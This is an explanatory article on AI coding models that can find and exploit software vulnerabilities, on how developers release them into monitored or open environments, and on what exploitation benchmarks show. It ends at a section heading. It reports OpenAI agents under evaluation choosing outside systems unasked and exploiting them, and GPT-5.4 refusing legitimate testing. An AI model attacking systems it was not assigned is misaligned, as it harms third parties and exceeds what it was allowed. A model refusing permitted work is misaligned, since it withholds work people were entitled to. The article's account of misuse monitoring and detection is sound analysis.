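# AI coding models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and their release into monitored environments

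## What vulnerabilities, exploits and monitored releases are

AI models that write and debug code well can also find security flaws in software, and the strongest can turn those flaws into working attacks. The skill is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. Since December 2025, two American developers in particular, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), have responded by keeping such models on platforms where their use can be monitored and by giving the least restricted versions only to vetted users. Chinese developers, meanwhile, let anyone download models that are nearly as capable.

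Keeping a model on a monitored platform helps only if the developer can tell an attacker's request from a defender's, and if the people it turns away cannot get the same help elsewhere. It is not obvious that either condition holds. Requests from attackers and defenders often look identical, because both groups start by looking for a flaw.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a programmer writes software for photo-sharing sites that reads the caption on each picture. She sets aside memory for 200 characters but forgets to check that each caption fits. For years this causes no problems, because people write short captions. But a longer caption overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data it needs. Someone who sends the right long caption can crash the site or, with much more skill, take control of the server.

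The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. The harmful caption is an exploit, which is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain access, data or control. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, and some are practically impossible, so a person or model that spots the missing check may still be unable to build the caption.

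Until the software's maintainers learn about the missing check, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch. The name refers to the number of days the maintainers have had to fix it. An attacker who finds the flaw at this stage can exploit it even against careful site owners, because they have no patch to install.

Now suppose a security researcher finds the flaw first. She would usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the maintainers, giving them time to write a fix, and withholding the details until the patch is out or an agreed deadline has passed. Publishing at once would warn attackers as well as the site owners. In this case, the maintainers add the length check, which takes one line of code, then release a new version and publish a notice.

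The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that is already public or has a patch but remains on systems where nobody has installed the patch. N stands for the number of days that have passed. Some site owners update the same night. Others wait for their monthly maintenance, and a few don't know that a product they bought contains the caption reader. Meanwhile, the patch is public, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one to see which line changed.

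Attackers and defenders race over the same flaw twice. Before disclosure they race to find it, and after disclosure attackers try to exploit it on each server before defenders install the update. A model that speeds up the search could help either side in the first race. In the second, a faster model helps a defender less if the delay comes from maintenance schedules and forgotten software.

A case from December 2025 went through most of these stages. The maintainers of React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, had just disclosed a critical vulnerability called React2Shell. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, wanted to see how well an OpenAI model could help him study it. As OpenAI recounts in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), he first showed the model the patch and asked which vulnerability it fixed, but this and many further prompts failed. He then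 led the model through the usual steps of defensive research, using a local test copy of the software and automated tests with malformed input, which revealed unexpected behaviour. Within a week he had found previously unknown vulnerabilities. He reported them privately, and the React team published three on 11 December.

Work on an N-day had thus led to the discovery of new zero-days, which were handled through coordinated disclosure. The account comes from a product announcement, and an expert guided the work throughout, so it is evidence that a late-2025 model could speed up a specialist, but not that the model could have done the work alone.

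### Coding agents and what surrounds them

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. To fix a bug, for example, it opens the relevant files, runs the program's tests, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the tests again. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a move from models that complete a few lines in an editor to models that work on their own "for hours or even days".

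The model cannot run a command itself. It writes the command as text, and other software runs it and returns the result as more text. That software is the harness, which includes everything around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts. On a long job, the record of past steps outgrows what the model can take in at once, so something has to condense it. A harness can also restrict what an agent can do. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.2‑Codex (the safety document published with the model) lists sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, and settings that limit its network access.

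Building a harness takes engineering work. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had to adapt the harness to the new model and track down bugs in how it presented information to the model. MacPherson's week with React suggests how much a model's setup can matter. The model got nowhere from a patch and a prompt, but it became useful once it had a test copy to probe and many attempts at it. His own guidance also contributed, though nobody can say how much. A statement about what "a model" can do in cybersecurity is therefore nearly always about a model in a particular harness, and the results depend partly on how that harness was written.

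### Four ways to release a model

A monitored environment is a platform where the developer hosts the model, sees how people use it, and can block requests or accounts. The developer's own products and API fit this definition. Another company's cloud fits it only partly, and downloadable weights don't fit it.

A developer sees the most of how its model is used when it offers the model only inside its own product. OpenAI released GPT‑5.2‑Codex and GPT‑5.3‑Codex this way. Paying ChatGPT users could reach them through Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI planned to give other software access later. OpenAI runs the model, supplies the harness and holds the user's account. The user's instructions, the commands the agent proposes and the results of those commands all pass through OpenAI's servers, because the model uses them to choose its next step.

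The developer can step in at any of these points. It can use a classifier (a separate model that labels requests or answers by risk) and block whatever the classifier flags. It can also reroute flagged requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors in Codex reroute high-risk traffic from GPT‑5.3‑Codex to the older GPT‑5.2, so the user still gets an answer, but from a model that is less capable at cybersecurity tasks.

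A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off, but users keep the code and findings they already have. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had a very large public user base, returned the next day after almost three weeks offline.

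An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive the answers. The developer still runs the model, so it can run classifiers on requests and answers, close an account, withdraw the model or reserve it for particular accounts. For example, OpenAI requires separate approval before a customer can use the model it lists as Daybreak Red, which is for advanced security testing. The name is an alias, so OpenAI can change which model it refers to.

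Developers have less context when customers use a model through an API. The customer writes the harness and the instructions, and may be passing on requests from thousands of people the developer knows nothing about. Many business customers had also negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of prompts and answers. The developer can then check each request as it passes, but cannot compare requests over time. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended that arrangement for its most capable models and began requiring 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them because, it argues in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests.

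Anthropic acknowledged that the rule caused problems with customers, and has since loosened it. In September it announced a scheme that keeps the data used for misuse detection in cloud storage controlled by the customer, and offered eligible customers zero retention until the scheme was ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). By 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). How much a developer can see of the use of its models through an API therefore depends partly on its contracts with customers, which can change within months.

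When a developer offers a model through another company's cloud, it may not be able to see directly how the model is used. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts run by AWS staff. AWS states in *Data protection* that the developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers.

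On Amazon Bedrock, AWS monitors use of the models instead of their developers. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the traffic that classifiers flag for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and its staff may read what the classifiers flag, although customers eligible for Anthropic's new scheme have zero retention until the end of 2026. These terms come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which also allows the company to suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions. Anthropic influences the monitoring indirectly, by making human review a condition of access to its strongest models. Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have neither an exemption nor the setting that permits review switched on. AWS's *Data retention* extends this rule to the newer Fable 5.2.

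The developer can still withdraw a model from a cloud platform, but it has to work through the host. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it came back first on Anthropic's own platforms, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow "as quickly as possible". The company that monitors a model's use may also differ from the one that sells access to it. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself, as it does for its own API.

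Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see their prompts or close their accounts. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), a commentary from the week of the Fable shutdown, states that "no remote switch can revoke the copy in your hands". The Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was using that permanence as a selling point for GLM‑5.2. It was a fair selling point for customers who had just lost Fable 5 overnight, although they would have to pay for the computers and take on the safety work.

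The developer's last real decision about an open-weight model is when to publish it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM‑5.3, was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

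### The main releases, December 2025 to November 2026

Developers used all four routes within a year, and they often split one model into two products. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and is available to approved organisations. Their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, never had a public version. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic gave it to a group of technology companies and maintainers of critical software under the name Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) dates that launch to April.

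OpenAI delayed its general-purpose GPT‑6 Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI later added GPT‑6 Cyber, which it trained specifically for security research and at first offered to only a few approved customers. Google similarly offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions. Anthropic announced the newest pair of models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, two months after it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

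In the table, "High" is the lower of the two levels of dangerous cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling such risks. The upper level is "Critical".

| Date | Model | Developer | How it first came out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT‑5.2‑Codex | OpenAI | In Codex, for paying users; below High | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | OpenAI | In Codex, for paying users; the first rated High | OpenAI |
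| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Project Glasswing partners only | MeriTalk; Quartz |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Fable for everyone, Mythos for trusted partners | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | GPT‑6 Astra | OpenAI | Release delayed after safety tests | Axios |
| August 2026 | GLM‑5.3 | Z.ai | Downloadable weights, after a two-week delay | Axios |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Fable for everyone, Mythos through trusted access | Anthropic |
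| 5 November 2026 | GPT‑6 Cyber | OpenAI | A few approved security customers | OpenAI; Shao |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Fable for everyone, Mythos by application | Anthropic |

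## Why skill at coding becomes skill at exploitation

Programmers spend much of their time debugging. When a program goes wrong, they have to work out which part of the code rests on a false assumption. A person looking for vulnerabilities does much the same work before anything has gone wrong. She reads the code, guesses where it relies on something it shouldn't, and runs the program to check.

For example, the site's programmer might discover the missing length check in the caption reader only when a customer's long caption crashes the server. A security researcher would spot it while reading the code and write a test to confirm it. To find the same faulty line, both have to see what the code does rather than what its author meant it to do.

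Anthropic's own searches for flaws closely resembled ordinary software work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes putting an open-source project in an isolated container, starting the company's standard coding agent, and giving it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and added debugging output where it needed more detail. It then either reported that it had found no flaw or described one with steps to reproduce it. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A company could use the same setup to find everyday bugs by changing only the prompt.

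Writing an exploit is also programming, but the programmer cannot edit the target software and controls only its input. In the photo site example, she has to write a caption that changes the right neighbouring data to the right values while the server keeps running. There is no manual for this, most mistakes crash the program, and operating systems include protections designed to make exploits fail. Engineers face milder versions of the problem when they fit software into a tiny device or connect two systems that nobody designed to work together. All of this work requires an exact understanding of what the machine does at every step, and patience with failed versions.

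Models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. According to the review, Mythos Preview's clear advance was in building exploits, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

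### Practice, retries and long attacks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Coding suits this method because tests can automatically score each program as a pass or a fail.

Many security tasks suit it equally well. Software tools can detect when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, and such a crash is close to proof of a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were genuine. To check exploits, a tester can hide a secret that only someone who controls the target could read. If the model returns the secret, the exploit worked, and no expert has to grade it.

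The same signals let a finished model retry cheaply. Anthropic's researchers ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Some flaws give a much poorer signal. Suppose a shop's website lets one customer read another's orders. Nothing crashes, and the site returns a normal page. To recognise the problem, a tester has to know whose orders they are and who is supposed to see them.

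A complete attack also takes far more than one exploit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and can occupy human experts for weeks. An agent has to plan, notice when a step has failed, and try another route without forgetting what it has learned. Long software projects require the same skills. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to assemble parts of exploits into whole attacks.

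Chaining also helps explain how skill at exploitation could jump while skill at coding improved gradually. If an attack needs 30 steps in a row and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the attack about 4% of the time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish about 55% of the time. Real agents can repeat a failed step, so the difference would be smaller. Still, a modest gain in reliability can turn an attack that almost never works into one that often does. Opus 4.6 built working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

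### Is cyber skill a by-product of general progress?

If coding and exploitation share this much, cyber skill should rise with coding skill whether or not a developer wants it to. AISI suggested as much on 30 April 2026, after it found OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 about level with Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported the institute's view that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more conditional, saying that further increases could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product. Test scores alone cannot show whether it is, because two companies could reach similar levels at similar times either through better coding or by training for exploitation directly.

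Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, and they attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but outsiders have to take its word for this. The model may also have learned about security flaws without explicit training, since any large collection of programming exercises probably includes bugs that were security flaws, along with their fixes.

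Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, comes closer to an experiment. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, repeats Anthropic's results from 250 attempts per model to build Firefox exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of them and Opus 5 in 52.4%. This sixfold increase without cyber training is the best published evidence that general progress also improves offensive skill.

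The same test is also evidence against the idea that skill at exploitation is purely a by-product. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of its attempts, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and ahead on some. If exploitation depended only on general ability, the two models' results should have been closer. Quartz (2026) reports that in another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% of the time against 80%) but fully exploited only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

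Anthropic says it created the gap deliberately by leaving some material out of training, according to SecurityWeek. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the two models may differ in other ways. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes part of the gap to the missing training, but also suggests that Opus 5 lacks some quality of larger models that lets Mythos 5 chain many exploits.

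Z.ai describes GLM‑5.3's cyber skill as unplanned, but accounts of the model's training conflict. GLM‑5.3 shares a base model with GLM‑5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" that the skill developed faster than the company expected. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train GLM‑5.3 as a dedicated security model, and that the skill appeared as the company gave it longer and more varied practice in software development. Axios, however, reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

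Both accounts could be true. The cyber exercises may have been a small part of the training, and the skill may have grown more than anyone would expect from them. In that case, "emergent" describes the company's surprise at the result. The model would still have practised attacking software, so GLM‑5.3 is poor evidence that exploitation skill is purely a by-product of coding skill.

OpenAI openly trains some models, such as GPT‑6 Cyber, for security work. The blog monkfrom.earth describes the earlier GPT‑5.4‑Cyber and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber as fine-tuned versions of general models, meaning that OpenAI trained them further for a narrower purpose. The blog argues that this training makes the models more permissive, not more capable, but offers no measurements to show that. The distinction is still useful, because a model that refuses fewer requests will complete more security tasks even if it has learned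 nothing new. We can therefore infer from the Cyber models that OpenAI thinks the extra training is worthwhile, but not how much skill it adds.

This evidence suggests that general progress alone now produces a model that finds flaws about as well as the best models and succeeds in building exploits much of the time. Targeted practice probably helps most with harder exploits.

### Specialised models against general ones

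In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues tried to measure what specialisation adds by testing six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside two security models. They concluded that cybersecurity needs its own models. All five researchers work for SuperIntel, which built both security models by further training an 80-billion-parameter open model on examples of attack and defence.

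In one test, each model read 150 short pieces of code in C, Java and Python, 78 of which contained a vulnerability. It had to decide which were vulnerable and name the type of flaw. SuperIntel entered only its defensive model in this test. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms.

| Model | Flaws found, of 78 | False alarms, of 72 | F1 |
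|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 0.873 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 0.811 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 0.774 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 0.714 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 58 | 24 | 0.705 |

SuperIntel's model came first mainly because it was cautious. The company trained it to give code the benefit of the doubt, and four of the general models found more of the real flaws. False alarms matter because a person has to investigate each one. But SuperIntel's model found only two more flaws than Codex 5.3 and raised four fewer false alarms, a lead that another set of 150 samples could easily reverse. Codex 5.3, OpenAI's coding model, was also the best general model, which suggests that skill at coding helps with finding flaws. Dahiya and colleagues give no score for the open model before its security training,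 so nobody can tell how much that training improved it.

In the other test, the researchers built five web applications containing 118 known vulnerabilities and had agents look for them without seeing the source code. Their main results all come from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. With only a prompt, it found 17 of the 118. With a browser tool and a professional web-testing tool, it found 36. When the researchers also gave it written procedures for each type of flaw, the count rose to 83. A version in which fixed code, rather than the model, ran the tests and confirmed the findings reached 68. (These totals are sums of the results for each application. For the first two set-ups they come to 14% and 31%, well above the 4–8% and 10–19% in the paper's abstract.)

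Claude did the work in both cases, so specialised models don't explain the rise from 36 to 83. SuperIntel's models confirmed about as many flaws as Claude had when the researchers put them into the version with fixed checks. Dahiya and colleagues themselves call methodology the main lever, so it is hard to see how this half of their study supports their conclusion. It supports a different conclusion, that general coding skill leaves out some professional know-how, which people can write down and put into the harness. Many of the planted flaws were of the kind that doesn't crash anything, as when a shop shows customers each other's orders. The procedures gave the agent another way to detect such flaws, for example by having it log in as two users and compare what each could see.

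The general models' results also depend on willingness as well as ability. GPT‑5.4 refused legitimate testing in two or three runs out of five, and the researchers had to leave it out of the full runs with written procedures. Gemini 3.1 Pro took part and found 48 of the 118 flaws, but it also reported 45 that did not exist. In longer runs it lost track of the task and began probing at random. Developers have since released stronger models, so the absolute scores are already out of date.

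### How the skill grew

A much broader review from November 2026 lets us trace the skill over time. For *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems have done in vulnerability research. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, rated systems on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. At the lowest level, a human does everything, and at the second-highest, the system completes a whole task on a given target without help. They also recorded how often the results held up, and based their conclusions on real software rather than benchmarks.

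In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps inside processes that people had designed, such as drafting a fix for an automated warning. The first agents able to plan a whole search appeared later that year and found zero-days. By about June 2025, an agent from the security company XBOW was working unattended, and 72% of its 886 closed reports proved genuine. In August, 97% of the zero-days reported by a system for Android apps were confirmed. By October 2025, half a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, agents were also writing patches without human intervention. Mythos Preview then found vulnerabilities in code that experts had examined for years, and outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

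The order is more certain than the exact dates. AI agents did most of the scoring. When two of the researchers first scored 16 categories themselves, they agreed with the agents on only 10. After the researchers clarified the rules and the agents rescored everything, agreement rose to 15 of 16.

In the history that Lbath and colleagues recorded, finding, proving and fixing flaws all advanced one level at a time, as they would if these skills were a by-product of steadily improving coding agents. But this history fits a combination of better general models and purpose-built harnesses at least as well as it fits model progress alone. Security specialists built several of the milestone systems around general models, and the record covers what the systems did, not how their models were trained.

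Models could patch vulnerabilities unattended about four months after they could find them unattended. A lag is to be expected, because a crash shows that a flaw is real, while a patch can pass every test and still leave the underlying cause in place. Models' patches did not hold up as often as an expert's until September 2026. Lbath and colleagues attribute that later date partly to how rarely anyone publishes patch success rates.

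### What coding teaches least

Lbath and colleagues end their assessment once a system has proved that a flaw is real. They leave out network intrusion and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), partly because there is no comparable way to check whether a system has done them correctly. Without an automatic check, it is also hard to train a model in these skills.

Avoiding detection is the clearest example of a skill that ordinary software work gives an agent no reason to learn. An agent can run a failing test 500 times without consequence, and this freedom to retry is a large part of what makes it effective. On a well-monitored network, the same habit would set off alarms. An intruder who sees no reaction also can't tell whether it has gone unnoticed or the defenders are quietly watching.

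Tests have mostly left this difficulty out. In April 2026, AISI ran Mythos Preview through simulated corporate networks that had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute planned to add monitoring and live incident response to later tests.

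Coding offers little practice in choosing targets either. A software engineer usually starts from a bug report or a request, whereas an attacker must decide which organisation is worth the effort and which of its systems look weak. Lbath and colleagues reserve the top level of their scale for agents that choose their own work, and found such agents only inside AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents under evaluation picked outside systems without being asked and exploited unknown flaws in them over days to weeks. The review rates models' results at this level as only capable, while unattended agents working on targets that people gave them had reached expert reliability.

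### Removing the offensive skill

Anthropic has tried to limit its models' cyber skill while improving their other abilities. Its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, mentions "efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, as quoted by ITPro. The Decoder reported that the model was much better at coding. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the system card as showing cyber skill similar to that of the previous model, Opus 4.6.

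Coding skill rose while cyber skill stayed roughly level, so the attempt may have had some effect. Without a second Opus 4.7 trained in the normal way for comparison, nobody outside the company can say how much. Anthropic did not rely on it, and released the model with new safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. Leaving cyber tasks out of training also did not keep the skill down for long. Three months later, Opus 5 succeeded in more than half of its Firefox attempts.

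Removing a model's skill at finding flaws would also damage its skill at debugging, because both depend on noticing where code fails to do what its author assumed. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. The skill of building exploits looks easier to separate, since Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is far behind it at building exploits.

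A model that could point out suspicious code but not exploit it would leave defenders with more reports to check by hand. A working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real, and Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits.

Exploitation skill would also be hard to keep out of an open-weight model. Z.ai more than doubled its results on exploitation benchmarks between GLM‑5.2 and GLM‑5.3 through post-training alone. Anyone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable training exercises could try to add the skill in the same way. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least control the model's further training.

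Anthropic limited both the training and the use of Opus 5. Any user may have the model search source code for vulnerabilities, because defenders need this. Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which people without the source code usually get software, because attackers use that kind of search more often.

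## How the capability is measured and what the tests found

A developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding how tightly to restrict it. OpenAI judges cyber skill against two written definitions. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Hardened targets are systems whose owners have added protections and switched off whatever they don't need.

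According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Testers measure this capability on substitutes, from short puzzles to whole simulated companies, because they can't let a model attack a real bank. Every substitute leaves out something that a real attacker would face. Most of the results below come from models with their cyber safeguards reduced or switched off, so the models may have done far more in these tests than they would for an ordinary customer.

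### Puzzles and web applications

In a capture-the-flag challenge, someone hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and the player must break in and read it. People compete at these puzzles for fun and training. OpenAI collected public challenges of professional difficulty that each required at least two exploitation steps, and gave the model a Linux computer with common attack tools. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

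The player knows that someone has planted a way in, doesn't have to navigate a large network, and has nobody watching for failed attempts. A high score shows that a model has certain technical skills but, as OpenAI acknowledges, is little evidence of whether it could combine them into a real operation.

The puzzles have also become too easy for the newest models. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time a year later. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used public set. OpenAI replaced its old puzzles with 63 that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had rarely solved. The GPT‑5.6 system card reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model before GPT‑6 Astra, then scored 96.7% on them. OpenAI has since retired the test.

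Scores from different rounds of testing are hard to compare. Digital Watch puts GPT‑5.5's pass rate on AISI's expert-level tasks at 71.4%, while the GPT‑5.6 system card gives AISI's figure for the same model as 85%. The tasks or the permitted effort may have differed.

CVE-Bench is closer to real attacks because it uses vulnerabilities found in real web applications. (CVE is the public catalogue of known flaws.) OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges. The model received a general description of its goal, but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it had to probe each application from outside. It made three attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI measured the share of attempts that succeeded rather than whether at least one did.

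OpenAI's experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench fairly straightforward. The company used them to measure how consistently models could exploit them, since an attacker who needs many attempts pays more and is easier to notice. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, though, not operating systems, where a flaw can do more damage. OpenAI retired this test too when it assessed Astra, because models' scores were too close to the maximum.

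### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

According to Anthropic, no public test of exploit building was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability when the company released the model in April 2026. Academic researchers soon published two that were hard enough, ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but their academic co-authors designed the test.

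The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In the photo-site example, the model would start with a long caption that crashes the server and have to turn it into one that takes over the server. Once the model has returned a secret from the target, another AI agent reads the record of the attempt to confirm that the model used the assigned flaw. A partial exploit receives no credit.

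Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences against exploits and gave each model two hours per flaw. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Exploits with defences off, of 898 | Exploits when repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
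| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM‑5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, including 71% of Mythos Preview's, so the first column overstates how many attacks would succeed against defended targets. Every model that had managed fewer than 20 exploits without the defences managed none with them, while the two strongest models, GPT‑5.5 and Mythos Preview, still managed dozens between them. GPT‑5.5 also exploited the Linux kernel 22 times and Mythos Preview 12 times, and no other model did so more than once.

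Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, which is consistent with Anthropic's attempt to limit the newer model's cyber capabilities. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after classifying a flaw as not exploitable. Its worse results may reflect less ability to exploit flaws, or just a tendency to stop sooner.

Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. The agents also broke into more targets than the table suggests. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets and GPT‑5.5 retrieved 210, but the judges rejected 69 and 90 of these, respectively, because the model had used a flaw other than the one being tested. Rejecting these makes the comparison between models fair, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

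In Anthropic's own Firefox test, the target similarly differed from the real product. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, the target was Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that surrounds it in the real browser. An attacker would also have to break out of that sandbox.

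ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. It contains 41 known V8 flaws, and for each one the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description, the patch, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The graders check for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A model gets five attempts at each flaw, and full marks if any of them reaches the last stage. The tests keep V8's normal protections where possible, but V8 is only one part of a browser. Government testers also use ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on a Chinese model.

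### Why a score of 100% proved little

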